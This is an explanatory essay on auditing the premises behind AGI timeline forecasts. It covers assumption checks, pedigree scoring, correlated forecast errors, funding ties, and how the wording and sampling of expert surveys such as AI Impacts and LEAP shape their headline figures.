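RAND developed assumption-based planning for the US Army around the end of the Cold War, when planning for a single most likely future had become risky. *Assumption-Based Planning* (Dewar, Builder and colleagues, 1993) defines an assumption as an assertion about the future that underlies an organisation's plans or operations. It calls an assumption important if the organisation would have to change its plans significantly if the assumption were false. Dewar's later book of the same title renamed such assumptions "load-bearing". An assumption is vulnerable if a plausible event could make it fail within the period the plan covers.

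Planners concentrate on assumptions that their plan depends on and that could plausibly fail. For each one, they choose a signpost, an event or threshold that would show the assumption weakening. They then look for actions that would help the assumption hold and actions that would prepare the organisation in case it fails.

In a draft of future Army doctrine, Dewar and colleagues found 23 assumptions, 15 explicit and eight implicit. One was that the Army would fight alongside other countries' forces. This mattered a great deal to the Army, but the doctrine would still have worked if the Army fought alone, so the assumption was not load-bearing. One of the implicit assumptions was that American long-range weapons would be effective in battle. If that had been false, the doctrine would have been in serious trouble.

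Dewar and colleagues advise looking for statements that reflect a choice. An army that decides to stress offensive operations must be assuming something about its enemies, whereas a promise to train high-quality soldiers would suit almost any future. They also recommend interviewing the people who made the plan and reading their speeches and earlier studies. To find assumptions the planners missed, Dewar suggests showing an outsider the list with the note "These are all the load-bearing assumptions we could think of". The outsider may well add something that seemed too obvious to write down.

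In the AGI review, for example, Sarma and colleagues state that they largely assume investment and technical progress will continue, even if at varying rates. They name several things that could stop this, including a technical plateau, tighter credit and a public backlash, but do not develop that scenario in detail. An auditor could mark the assumption as load-bearing and vulnerable, and choose two successive quarters of falling investment in data centres as a signpost.

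Assumption-based planning is less useful for judging whether a premise is sound today. Dewar and colleagues deliberately left validity out of their definition, so planners can learn that their whole plan depends on an estimate without learning that the estimate was a guess.

*A Tradecraft Primer* (CIA, 2009) describes the key assumptions check. Analysts write down a conclusion they have already reached, list everything that must be true for it to hold, and challenge each item. They ask how confident they are in the assumption and why, what could undermine it, and whether it was once true but is less so now. The primer uses the 2002 sniper attacks around Washington as an example. The working theory was that the sniper was a lone white man in a white van, but the killers were two Black men in a blue car.

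That theory contained no assumption about the future, so a planner looking for vulnerable forecasts could easily have missed it. The key assumptions check is better at catching beliefs about the present that people have come to treat as facts. It takes only a meeting, but a team whose members all share a belief may approve it again, so Dewar's outsider is useful here too.

NUSAP (numeral, unit, spread, assessment, pedigree) is a notation for numbers that policymakers rely on. Silvio Funtowicz and Jerome Ravetz set it out in *Uncertainty and Quality in Science for Policy* (1990). Spread is the range of error the producers report, assessment is a judgement of how reliable the figure is, and pedigree describes how the producers arrived at it. Auditors often score pedigree from 0 to 4 on several criteria, as in this example with illustrative scores.

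| Criterion | METR's time horizon, as a measure of AI's ability to do AI research | The human brain's computing capacity, as a guide to what AGI needs |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy: how closely the number tracks the thing of interest | 2 | 1 |
| Empirical basis: from speculation (0) to large samples of direct measurements (4) | 3 | 1 |
| Method: from no visible rigour (0) to best available practice (4) | 3 | 2 |
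| Validation: from none (0) to comparison with independent measurements (4) | 1 | 0 |
| Total out of 16 | 9 | 4 |

The brain's capacity is a premise of *Biological Anchors*, Ajeya Cotra's influential 2020 model. This premise scores poorly because estimates of that capacity differ by orders of magnitude, and because, as Sarma and colleagues observe, the step from matching the brain's computation to having AGI is an assumption. METR's time horizon scores better because METR tests models directly, but success at its tasks may not carry over to research. The horizon would get a 4 for proxy if the auditor only wanted to know how models perform on those tasks. Because the scores are judgements, two people should score separately and discuss any large gaps.

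Pedigree scoring can identify a number that looks precise but has a weak basis, which the two procedures for finding assumptions may miss. It doesn't show whether the number matters to the result, so the auditor still needs the last column of the register.

Sensitivity auditing extends the inquiry to why someone built a model and how they are using it. Andrea Saltelli and colleagues proposed seven rules in *What do I make of your latinorum?* (2013), which amount to the following:

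1. Check whether anyone is using the mathematics to impress people or to close down an argument.
2. Hunt for assumptions, especially unstated ones.
3. Check whether the producers have played down the uncertainty in their inputs to get a definite answer.
4. Find the assumptions that the result is sensitive to before critics do.
5. Make the model open enough for outsiders to examine.
6. Do the right sums, which means checking that the model answers the question that matters.
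7. Test the uncertain inputs together, across their whole range.

The other procedures tend to accept the question as given. An auditor could find every premise behind an AGI date sound and still object, under the sixth rule, that the minister needed to know something else. Sarma and colleagues come close to this objection when they recommend preparing for a range of AI futures. The rules are less useful for comparing two weak numbers, where pedigree scores are more precise.

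### Testing one claim: agreement between independent methods

According to Sarma and colleagues, expert surveys, prediction markets and computing-based models have all moved towards earlier dates for AGI, and this consistency across independent methods strengthens the signal, although all the methods have significant limitations. The reasoning is sound if the methods really are independent, because they are then unlikely to share the same error. But methods that rely on the same source could all be wrong together.

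METR's time horizon is an obvious candidate for a measurement that many forecasts share. Researchers who extrapolate trends use it directly, and Eli Lifland and colleagues drew on it for the forecast they published alongside *AI 2027*. Participants on prediction platforms can consult it too. Sarma and colleagues themselves cite it as evidence of how soon AI might automate AI research. If METR's tasks make models look more capable than they are, many of these forecasts will be too early for the same reason.

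But METR published its horizon measure in March 2025, so it can be a shared input only to forecasts made after that. Cotra had already moved her median from about 2050 to about 2040 in 2022, and the survey median had moved to 2047 in 2023. Even the respondents in the latest AI Impacts round answered in December 2024. The measure could have contributed to part of the shift on Metaculus, where the median moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026.

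The earlier shifts probably have a broader common cause, which is that everyone saw the same language models improve. Many forecasters also rely on the same scaling laws, which are observed relationships between a model's performance and the computing power and data used to train it. It is reasonable for forecasters to respond to the same good evidence, but their agreement then adds little to that evidence. If the evidence misleads one of them, it will probably mislead the others.

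The people behind these forecasts overlap too. Cotra built her model for Open Philanthropy, a funder now called Coefficient Giving, and Tom Davidson published two more of the frameworks in the RAND review through the same organisation. In January 2023 the forecasting team Samotsvety updated its AGI dates for a literature review by Epoch AI. Epoch's reviewers then rated Samotsvety's forecast the most credible of the judgement-based forecasts they considered. Cotra and *AI 2027*'s lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, both gave feedback on the RAND review. So did Arvind Narayanan, who expects AI to transform the economy slowly, which suggests that Sarma and colleagues wanted criticism. They thank all three for feedback in the acknowledgements but don't name them as peer reviewers, so the register shouldn't either.

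As further evidence of convergence, Sarma and colleagues cite an "independent European policy assessment" that placed AGI plausibly between 2030 and 2040, or earlier. Their reference list shows that RAND, which published their review, also published this assessment. The two have different authors, so the assessment may be independent in that sense. But it is weaker support than it sounds because, by Sarma and colleagues' own description, it examined the same evidence as the review. The register should record it as a second reading of that evidence.

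Elsewhere in the review, Sarma and colleagues are more cautious, warning that forecasters and AI companies share social networks and incentives, which can produce correlated errors. They add that the companies investing most in AI often make the boldest claims about it, so forecasts and spending reinforce each other. Yet they rate capital investment as a highly robust signal, on a scale that they say assesses consistency and independence.

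A simple formula shows how much correlated errors matter. Suppose there are k sources whose errors have the same variance, v, and that r is the correlation between the errors of any two of them, from 0 for unrelated errors to 1 for identical ones. The error of their average has a variance of v(1 + (k − 1)r)/k. For n fully independent sources it would be v/n. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of sources:

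n = k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

With five sources and a correlation of 0.6, n is 5 / (1 + 4 × 0.6), or 5 / 3.4, which is about 1.5.

| Correlation between errors | Effective number of sources, out of five |
|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0 |
| 0.3 | 2.3 |
| 0.6 | 1.5 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 |

Collecting more sources of the same kind hardly helps. At a correlation of 0.6, a hundred sources count as about 1.66 independent ones, and adding more can never bring the total above 1.67, so two independent sources would be better evidence.

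Nobody can measure r for AGI forecasts yet, because their errors are unknown until AGI arrives. The auditor has to judge r from the data and people the forecasts share, then try several values to see whether the conclusion still holds. Agreement alone is a poor guide to r, since two accurate forecasters will agree even if their errors are unrelated. The formula also assumes that every pair of sources is equally correlated, but two computing-based models probably have more in common with each other than with a survey.

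Counting the same evidence twice can also distort a single forecast. *From Narrative to Auditable Forecasts* (Cao, Du and colleagues, 2026) describes a forecasting system in which a language model records its baseline calculation and key assumptions, then adjusts the odds for each further factor. Suppose the baseline is 20 percent, or odds of 1 to 4, and two news reports each seem to double the odds. Together they raise the odds to 1 to 1, or 50 percent. If both reports describe the same event, only one doubling is justified, and the forecast should be 33 percent. The system therefore merges, revises or discards factors that share a cause. A language model makes that decision, so a person should check it, which is possible because the system records each factor separately.

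For the RAND claim, the shift towards earlier dates is well documented, and agreement across the methods adds some support, but much less than the number of methods suggests. Giving more attention to forecasts with different inputs would help. One example is Davidson's framework, which estimates the chance of AGI from how often past efforts to develop transformative technologies succeeded. Sarma and colleagues report that this framework generally gives later dates than the other models, although the gap narrows a lot under some settings. Davidson also wrote one of those other models, so a shared author doesn't always mean shared inputs.

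### Funding and institutional ties

The register should also record who paid for each premise and what they received in return. Sarma and colleagues disclose that RAND initiated the review itself and paid for it from operating income and philanthropic gifts and grants. They direct readers to a list of donors and state that donors have no influence over findings. Another RAND centre names seven sources of gifts, including Longview, Good Ventures and Coefficient Giving, in its report on 26 AGI games held between June 2025 and February 2026, and gives the same assurance about donor influence.

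Coefficient Giving has therefore supported both Cotra's model of when AGI might arrive and exercises about what to do when it does. An auditor should note the connection but not infer from the games report that the same donor paid for the review. A disclosure identifies who might have had an interest in the result, but not whether that interest affected it. The assurance that it didn't comes from the organisation that took the money. Donors can also influence a field without changing any findings, by choosing which questions to fund.

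Sarma and colleagues want forecasting institutions to be independent of the organisations whose futures they predict. One of their reasons is the dispute over FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems that Epoch AI developed to test AI models. OpenAI paid for its development and had access to most of the problems and solutions. The mathematicians who contributed problems did not learn this until the day OpenAI announced its o3 model's score. The access is more worrying than the money, because a company that has the answers could train a model on them. But this does not prove that o3's score was inflated. Testing the model on problems that OpenAI had never seen would give much better evidence of whether it was.

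Forecasters with no ties to the AI industry may have to guess at figures that insiders can look up, because the companies hold the best data. Sarma and colleagues also argue that AI companies are best placed to measure how much AI is speeding up their own research, and want them to record this in formats they could later share. It therefore helps to note a producer's access to data alongside its ties.

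A result's funding source is a reason to check the result carefully, but doesn't refute it. If an AI company's forecast uses public data, and someone with no stake in the company reproduces it, the company's motives no longer matter much. A charity with no commercial interest can still make an arithmetic mistake. The same scrutiny should apply to a donor who fears catastrophe and to a company that wants light regulation, since both may prefer a particular answer.

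### Premises that a language model supplied

OpenAI's GPT-5.1, Google's Gemini 3 Pro and later Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 drafted most of the RAND review, using outlines and direction that the lead researcher supplied between October and December 2025. The research team then checked and revised the text over dozens of exchanges. They corrected wrong publication years, misattributed quotations and citations of papers that did not exist. They also found drafts that conflated distinct concepts or made claims sound more certain than they were in the source. Sarma and colleagues saw no sign that the errors pushed the analysis in a particular direction, though they watched for blind spots that the models might share.

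For a document like this, the "who supplied it" column needs more detail, because a premise may have come from the researcher's outline, a model's training data or a source added during revision. Where a model drafted from memory, the claim may have come before the citation, so the auditor should check that the cited source supports the claim as worded. It also helps to record the model version and keep the prompts and drafts. Sarma and colleagues warn that nobody may be able to repeat their process exactly, because newer models have replaced the ones they used.

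OpenAI, Google and Anthropic are also among the companies whose progress the review assesses. That belongs in the register for the same reason a grant would, though it is not evidence of a slant, especially as people made the substantive decisions. The models probably also learned from many of the same blogs and forums, where much of the literature on AGI forecasting appears. If three of them summarise that literature and their errors have a correlation of 0.8, they count as about 1.2 independent sources.

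## How to check what was asked and how the answer was reported

The question is usually the easiest premise of a survey to check, because the organisers normally publish it. An auditor can compare the question and answer scale that respondents saw with the headline that followed. Changing a few words of the question in the headline can move a date by decades, and both journalists and careful research groups make such changes.

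### Every task or every occupation

AI Impacts asks in two ways when machines will outperform people at everything. One question is about HLMI, which was defined earlier and concerns tasks, and the other is about full automation of labour, which is reached when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. For both questions, AI Impacts told respondents to ignore anything for which being human is an intrinsic advantage, such as serving on a jury, and to "think feasibility, not adoption". A country's ban on robot surgeons would therefore not delay either date, as long as someone could build them.

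In every survey round, the forecasts for full automation were more than half a century later than those for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), even though the two events look almost identical. A surgeon's job consists of tasks such as reading scans, operating and talking to patients, so machines that do all of those tasks better can presumably do the job. Grace and colleagues reason that by the time HLMI arrived, full automation would have arrived already or be close.

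| Survey | 50 percent chance of HLMI | 50 percent chance of full automation | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |
| December 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 |

The last row comes from Portfolio's news report on the latest round, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. Anyone relying on those figures should check them against the paper.

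Between 2016 and 2022, the 50 percent date for HLMI moved one year earlier while the date for full automation moved 28 years later, so a minister's impression of the trend would have depended on which question an adviser quoted. The dates for a 10 percent chance were much closer together in the 2023 survey, at 2027 for HLMI and 2037 for full automation. The wording therefore matters less to a government preparing for a one-in-ten possibility than to one planning around the 50 percent date.

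*AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* explains that AI Impacts put the two questions to different people, so the gap between the answers does not mean that anyone contradicted themselves. But people were assigned at random, so the two groups should have held similar views on average. Grace and colleagues say they do not know what causes the gap, and Portfolio reports that it still puzzled the researchers in the latest round.

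The questions differed in ways that could have affected the answers. Only the HLMI respondents were told to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The others first estimated when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then named an occupation they expected to be among the last automated. Someone who has just thought about the hardest job to automate may well give a later date for all jobs. The word "occupation" may also bring to mind responsibility for mistakes or dealing with clients in a way that "task" does not. Some respondents may also have thought about adoption despite the instruction not to.

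AI Impacts could distinguish between these explanations with an experiment. It could give the assumption about science to a random half of the people asked about full automation, and remove the questions about particular occupations for another random half. Until someone does this, there is no good reason to treat either date as the researchers' real view.

Grace and colleagues also estimated the timeline a third way. They asked respondents how far their own area of AI had come towards human level during their careers, then projected that rate forward. The median projection was 19 years, much closer to the 24 years for HLMI than to the 93 years for full automation. This gives the earlier date only modest support, because reaching human level in one area is easier than outperforming people at everything.

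An auditor should therefore expect to see both dates, but headlines usually contain only one. In *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?*, Grace (2022) acknowledged that her HLMI headline "biasedly" left out the answers about full automation. The PYMNTS headline *AI Experts Predict Human-Level Intelligence Could Arrive by 2047* omits the 2116 date.

Sarma and colleagues list the 69-year gap as a framing effect, but the gap is puzzling only under the definition of HLMI that respondents saw. Under the wrong definition that Sarma and colleagues give, mentioned earlier, machines only have to match a typical human in most professions, and such machines could well arrive decades before machines that beat every worker at every job.

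### A year for a probability, or a probability for a year

AI Impacts also varied how people gave their answers. In the fixed-probability form, respondents gave the number of years until they thought the chance of HLMI would reach 10, 50 and 90 percent. In the fixed-year form, they gave the chance of HLMI within certain periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years.

A consistent person should express the same belief in the fixed-probability and fixed-year forms of the question. Suppose a researcher thinks HLMI has the same chance of arriving each year if it has not already arrived, and a 50 percent chance of arriving within 25 years. In the fixed-probability form, the researcher's answer for a 50 percent chance is 25 years. In the fixed-year form, the answers are about 24 percent within 10 years, 43 percent within 20 and 75 percent within 50. A curve drawn through those three points reaches 50 percent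 at 25 years.

The two groups gave very different answers. In 2023 the fixed-probability group's forecast reached 50 percent after 17 years, in 2040, and the fixed-year group's after 34 years, in 2057. Fixed-year answers had also given later dates in 2016 and 2022. Perhaps people take the periods printed in the question as a guide to what range is reasonable, or are reluctant to give a high probability to anything dramatic within 10 years.

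The 2047 date combines answers to both forms of the question, each given to about half the respondents. If AI Impacts had used only one form, it could have published 2040 or 2057 even though respondents' views were the same. This 17-year difference is larger than the much-discussed 13-year shift between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. Anyone who compares a fixed-year survey with a later fixed-probability survey may therefore mistake the effect of the question's form for a large change of opinion.

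This objection does not explain the shift between 2022 and 2023. AI Impacts used both forms of the question in both years, and Grace and colleagues found a statistically significant change when they compared only the fixed-probability answers. Even the fixed-year group's forecast of 34 years was shorter than the combined 2022 forecast of 37 years.

Press reports tend to omit the form of the question. Portfolio reports that respondents to the latest survey estimated the year in which the probability of HLMI would reach 50 percent. If AI Impacts again used both forms of the question, this is true of only some respondents.

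Portfolio also writes that the time horizon shrank from 45 years to 18 in eight years. The arithmetic is right, since 2061 was 45 years after the 2016 survey and 2042 is 18 years after the 2024 one. But eight of those 27 years simply passed. The forecast date itself moved 19 years earlier. The difference was even more misleading in 2022, when Grace wrote that the timeline had become about eight years shorter since 2016. Six of the eight years had passed on the calendar, and the expected date had moved by only two, from 2061 to 2059. (The later journal article gives 2060.)

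### When a share of votes becomes a probability

In the first wave of LEAP, in summer 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute described three states AI might reach by the end of 2030. In the "rapid" scenario, AI writes Pulitzer-worthy novels, does years of research in days or weeks, and develops new cures for cancer on its own. In the "slow" scenario, it can handle about half of the freelance software jobs that would take an experienced person eight hours, and household robots can load a dishwasher in some homes. The "moderate" scenario falls in between.

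The institute then asked panelists to predict a future vote: at the end of 2030, "what percent of LEAP panelists will choose" each scenario "as best matching the general level of AI progress"? The average answer for the rapid scenario was 23 percent. But in November 2025 the institute reported, in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) and a forum announcement, *Introducing LEAP*, that the average expert saw a 23 percent chance of rapid progress.

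Bouchard (2025), in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey*, objected that a predicted share of votes is not a probability. A panelist who is 51 percent sure that 30 percent of the panel will choose a scenario should answer 30 percent, and so should one who is 99 percent sure. Bouchard compared this to an election, where a forecast that Joe Biden will win 55 percent of the vote doesn't mean he has a 55 percent chance of winning. His chance could be far higher.

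The blogger titotal persuaded the institute that this was an error, after Bouchard had failed to. According to titotal, the institute had mixed up three questions. It had asked what percentage of panelists would choose the rapid scenario. A footnote described the answer as the probability that panelists would choose that scenario, and the main text treated it as the probability that rapid progress would happen.

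The expected share of a panel choosing "rapid" can be far from the median share. Suppose an expert gives rapid progress a 30 percent chance, and expects 90 percent of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 5 percent if it doesn't. The expected share is 0.30 × 90 + 0.70 × 5, or 30.5 percent. But the median share is 5 percent, because there is a 70 percent chance that only 5 percent of the panel will choose "rapid".

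| Expert's own probability of rapid progress | Expected share of the panel | Median share of the panel |
|---|---|---|
| 5 percent | 9.25 percent | 5 percent |
| 30 percent | 30.5 percent | 5 percent |
| 60 percent | 56 percent | 90 percent |

When an expert's own probability is 30 percent, the expected share happens to be close to it, but when the probability is 5 percent, the expected share is almost double. The share an expert should submit depends on the scoring rule. The institute scores these answers by squared error, which rewards the expected share, whereas scoring by absolute error would reward the median. Few people would work this out during a long survey, and members of the public answered the question too.

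One of the report's authors defended the question in a reply to Bouchard. In 2030 people may disagree about which scenario came true, so the institute needed a way to decide which one had if it wanted to reward accurate forecasts. It chose to rely on the panel's later judgement, a method called intersubjective resolution. This is a good reason to ask about the panel's vote, but it doesn't explain why the institute asked for a percentage of panelists. It could have asked for the chance that most panelists would choose "rapid", which the same vote would settle. The expert in the example would then answer 30 percent, because a majority chooses "rapid" only if rapid progress happens.

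By 2 December 2025 the institute had corrected both the report and the announcement. Both now state that the average expert thinks 23 percent of LEAP panelists will choose the rapid scenario. That wording matches the question, but it doesn't show how respondents understood the question. The scenarios and instructions were three and a half pages long, and at least one superforecaster who took part later said he had misread the question.

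How much the error matters depends on how the experts read the question and how they expected the panel to split. If everyone gave the expected share, and expected the panel to split as in the worked example, an average answer of 23 percent implies an average probability of about 21 percent. If they instead expected 70 percent of the panel to choose "rapid" when it was true and 15 percent when it was not, the same answer implies about 15 percent. If everyone misread the question and gave their own probability, the reported 23 percent is correct. The true figure could also be higher, because an expert who gave the median share might have written 5 percent while believing the probability was 40 percent. The institute told its critics that the error had no large effect on its results, which seems fair for the report as a whole, since this was one of 18 questions. But the answers are too ambiguous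 to support a decision that depends on whether the probability is 15 or 23 percent.

Bouchard also objected to the choice of scenarios. None of the three described stagnation, so panelists who expected it had to choose "slow", along with those who expected capable household robots. The announcement had described the 28 percent for "slow" as the chance that the scenario would happen as written. The report's author agreed to add that panelists had chosen the best match of the three.

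The remaining criticism is harder to settle. Bouchard thought that such an ambitious "slow" scenario might lead panelists to treat a lot of progress as the minimum, and noted that Metaculus forecasters did not expect a reliable, general household robot until mid-2032. The comparison is imperfect, because the robots in the slow scenario are slower than people and sometimes need guidance. The author replied that some people thought the slow scenario had already happened. As Bouchard pointed out, we can't tell how much a question's wording biased the answers if everyone saw the same version. To measure that, the institute would have to give a random group a version that included stagnation.

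### How a condition disappears from a headline

LEAP's eighth wave, in April and May 2026, included a better-constructed question about AGI. The Forecasting Research Institute asked for the probability that more than half of LEAP panelists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and then for the year this would happen, if it happened at all. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median expert gives an 80 percent chance of agreement before 2100. The median year is 2050 if agreement comes before 2100.

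In its heading for these results, the institute says most experts think AGI will arrive before 2100, then gives "a median forecast that it will occur by 2050". It states the condition correctly in the text below, but someone who read only the heading would probably conclude that experts see a 50 percent chance of AGI by 2050.

A person who held both median views would give AGI an 80 percent chance of arriving before 2100 and, if it did, a 50 percent chance of arriving by 2050. The overall chance by 2050 would then be 0.80 × 0.50, or 40 percent. The institute also gives conditional chances of 25 percent by 2039 and 75 percent by 2065, which become 20 and 60 percent overall. If the overall chance rises evenly between 2050 and 2065, it reaches 50 percent in about 2057 or 2058, so leaving out the condition makes AGI seem seven or eight years closer.

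Even 40 percent is only a rough guide to what the panel thinks, because the two medians may come from different people. The following example uses three invented experts.

| Expert | Chance of AGI before 2100 | Chance by 2050, if before 2100 | Chance by 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 50 percent | 50 percent | 25 percent |
| Ben | 80 percent | 10 percent | 8 percent |
| Chloe | 95 percent | 90 percent | 85.5 percent |
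| Median | 80 percent | 50 percent | 25 percent |

Multiplying the medians of the first two columns gives 40 percent, but the median expert gives only a 25 percent chance by 2050. If the second column's answers were swapped among the three people, so that Ana said 10 percent, Ben 90 and Chloe 50, the medians of the first two columns would stay the same. But the three chances by 2050 would become 5, 72 and 47.5 percent, with a median of 47.5. An auditor therefore needs each person's two answers, to multiply them before taking the median.

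The report defines AGI in two different ways. In the main text, AGI is a commercially available system that can outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every primarily non-physical occupation. It must do so on at least 90 percent of the useful non-physical tasks in each occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. A footnote defines AGI as a system that outperforms the top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. The footnote's standard of performance is harder to meet than the 90th percentile, but it sets no limit on cost. The auditor should find out which wording the panelists saw before comparing their date with any other.

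Other definitions of AGI are much looser. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* describes a poll of 103 AI researchers by the news site Cybernews in October 2026. The poll defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks it was not trained for. Of the researchers, 22.3 percent thought AGI already existed, and another 24.3 percent expected it within two years. A headline that presented both this result and LEAP's 2050 as forecasts of "AGI" would be comparing different events. The people polled were also different, which may explain part of the contrast.

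### Percentages and odds

For very unlikely events, the answer scale can affect the result more than anything in the question. Bouchard cites a 2023 survey in which the Forecasting Research Institute asked about the chance of human extinction by 2100. The median was 5 percent when respondents answered with a percentage. It was 1 in 15 million, or 750,000 times lower, when they answered in the form "1 in X" and saw examples such as the chance of being struck by lightning.

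The odds format and the examples could both plausibly have contributed to the difference, but this comparison can't show how much came from each because both changed at once. People tend to answer in whole numbers, and 1%, the smallest whole percentage above zero, is 150,000 times larger than 1 in 15 million. Someone who thinks an event is extremely unlikely has to write a string of zeros to express that as a percentage. The examples may also have suggested that tiny numbers were expected.

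The difference could easily reverse a policy decision. Suppose a government values the loss from a catastrophe at 100 trillion euros, and a programme would remove a tenth of the risk. If the risk is 5 percent, the programme saves an expected 500 billion euros. If it is 1 in 15 million, the programme saves an expected 670,000 euros or so, which might not cover its costs.

LEAP argued that this is a problem of measuring very low probabilities and shouldn't be treated as an ordinary effect of question wording. That seems right, and it is a reason not to discount the 80 percent for AGI because of the extinction result. Wording has had a much smaller effect on other questions about catastrophe. In 2023, AI Impacts asked researchers in several ways about outcomes as bad as human extinction, and the share who gave at least a 10 percent chance ranged from 38 to 51 percent. Portfolio reports that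 in the December 2024 survey, the average answer was 18.3 percent for the general version and 18.2 percent for all three versions together. But similar answers to differently worded questions don't rule out a large effect from changing the scale.

### Comparing the headline with the question

An auditor can usually make the comparison in an afternoon:

1. Find the questionnaire, including the instructions and any earlier questions that could have influenced the answer.
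2. Write down exactly what has to happen for the event to count, who decides whether it has happened, and what respondents had to assume.
3. Write down what the number measures. It might be a probability, a calendar year, a number of years from the survey or a share of people.
4. Look for other versions of the question, and record all the results.
5. Rewrite the headline using only what the first four steps established, then compare it with the published one.
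6. Work out whether the difference would change the decision.

Another heading from LEAP's eighth wave states that experts predict AI will complete eight-hour tasks with 80 percent success by 2030 on METR's benchmark. The 80 percent is the model's success rate on software tasks of that length, not the experts' confidence in the forecast. The text under the heading reports that the median expert gives a 50 percent probability of AI reaching this level in 2030 or earlier.

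The rewritten headline would be "Median expert sees even odds that AI will reach 80 percent success on eight-hour software tasks by 2030". A department that read the original headline might schedule its safeguards for the end of 2030, when the median expert's forecast implies a 50 percent chance that they would be late.

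## How to check who was asked and how their answers were combined

Even a well-worded question can produce a misleading headline if the respondents are unusual or the organisers combine the answers in a way that doesn't suit the decision. An auditor therefore needs to know whom the organisers invited, who replied, and how the organisers turned the replies into one number.

### Who replied to the AI Impacts survey

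For its 2023 survey, AI Impacts tried to invite everyone who had published in 2022 at any of six leading AI venues. It collected about 21,800 names and found email addresses for 20,066, of which 18,459 worked. Replies came from 2,778 people, a response rate of 15 percent, which Grace and colleagues consider typical for a large survey of experts.

The invitation list limits what the survey can show, however many people reply. It includes authors of recent papers, who know the technology well, but leaves out most economists and officials, and researchers at AI companies who no longer publish. The 2022 survey used only two of the six venues, but adding the other four doesn't explain why the date for HLMI moved 13 years earlier. Authors from the old and new venues gave dates only about a quarter of a year apart.

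Non-response bias occurs when the people who reply hold different views from those who don't. A low response rate leaves room for this bias but doesn't prove that it exists. In 2023, 38 percent of respondents gave at least a 10 percent chance to an extremely bad outcome from HLMI, such as human extinction. If none of the 85 percent who didn't reply held this view, the true share among everyone invited would be about 6 percent, and if all of them did, it would be about 91 percent. Neither extreme is believable, but if the people who didn't reply were half as likely as respondents to hold this view, the true share would be 22 percent rather than 38.

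AI Impacts took sensible precautions. It paid respondents $50, after a pilot showed that payment clearly raised the response rate, and sent at least four reminders. Its emails described the topic only as the future of AI progress, so that people worried about extinction would have no special reason to take part. But they also named some of the organisers and linked to earlier surveys, so anyone curious could work out what the survey was likely to cover.

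Grace and colleagues also checked afterwards for bias in who had replied, using public information to compare random samples of 369 respondents and 589 non-respondents. People in industry were 61 percent as common among respondents as among non-respondents, and women were 66 percent as common. Authors with at least 1,000 citations were 69 percent as likely to reply as invitees in general, and people in Asia were 84 percent as likely.

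These gaps matter only if the groups answer differently. Respondents who had been undergraduates in Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than the others, and they made up about 39 percent of those who answered the question. Their share should have been about 46 percent, if we treat living in Asia as equivalent to having studied there. Correcting the share would move the forecast date less than one year earlier, so auditors have little reason to spend much time on this imbalance.

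The comparison cannot detect differences in opinion between people with the same recorded characteristics. Two professors of the same age, sex, region and seniority may disagree about AI, and perhaps only the worried one replies. Grace and colleagues also note that only 10.3 percent of respondents had given "a great deal" of thought to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines, which makes it unlikely that committed activists dominated the survey. But nobody knows the figure for people who didn't reply. If it were 3 percent, people with a strong interest would be heavily over-represented.

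That would affect the results, because respondents who had thought more about the subject gave a median chance of 9 percent to extinction or similar disempowerment, compared with 5 percent among those who had thought little about it. One table in the paper shows a much larger difference, but it probably contains an error. In that table, 71 percent of those who had thought more gave extremely bad outcomes more than a 10 percent chance, which would put their median above 10 percent. The next table lists that median as 5 percent.

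A follow-up study would be a better test. The organisers could pick 200 non-respondents at random, offer each several hundred dollars to answer a single question, and compare their answers with those of the original respondents.

### Four kinds of expert in LEAP

The Forecasting Research Institute recruited the experts it thought policymakers were most likely to consult for LEAP's panel. Over the first three waves, the panel included 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists, many of them from think tanks. The computer scientists included highly cited authors, and the industry group included staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

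Some kinds of expert were much easier to recruit than others. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* lists 1,640 industry professionals as potential participants, of whom 57 (3.5 percent) completed a survey. Among policy specialists, 96 of 881 (11 percent) did. These counts use the category under which the institute first found each person, and some panelists later changed category. Only 8 percent of first-wave respondents worked at a leading AI lab, compared with 18 percent of the people invited.

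The institute also found that 28 percent of respondents, but only 14 percent of invitees, had ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with money and careers. Many people in the movement worry about catastrophe from AI. The institute deliberately defined these ties broadly, counting anyone whose work focused on AI safety.

The institute corrects for such imbalances by giving more weight to people from under-represented groups. Suppose the panelists with ties to effective altruism give some event an average chance of 40 percent, and the rest give 20 percent. The raw average is 0.28 × 40 + 0.72 × 20, or 25.6 percent. Cutting the first group's weight from 28 to 14 percent lowers the average to 22.8 percent. The institute reports that reweighting did not substantially change any of its results, which suggests that imbalances in the characteristics it used mattered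 little. But reweighting can't correct for differences in opinion between the lab employees who joined and those who declined.

Computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists gave broadly similar forecasts. The institute compared each pair of groups on every question that clearly concerned the speed of AI progress, and found statistically significant differences in 32 of 408 comparisons. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* describes this as similar to what chance would produce, but chance would produce only about 20 at the 5 percent threshold, so a few of the 32 may be real. The groups were also too small to reveal modest differences. The results still suggest that no two groups consistently differed by a large amount, which is evidence against the idea that economists are generally sceptical and industry staff generally optimistic.

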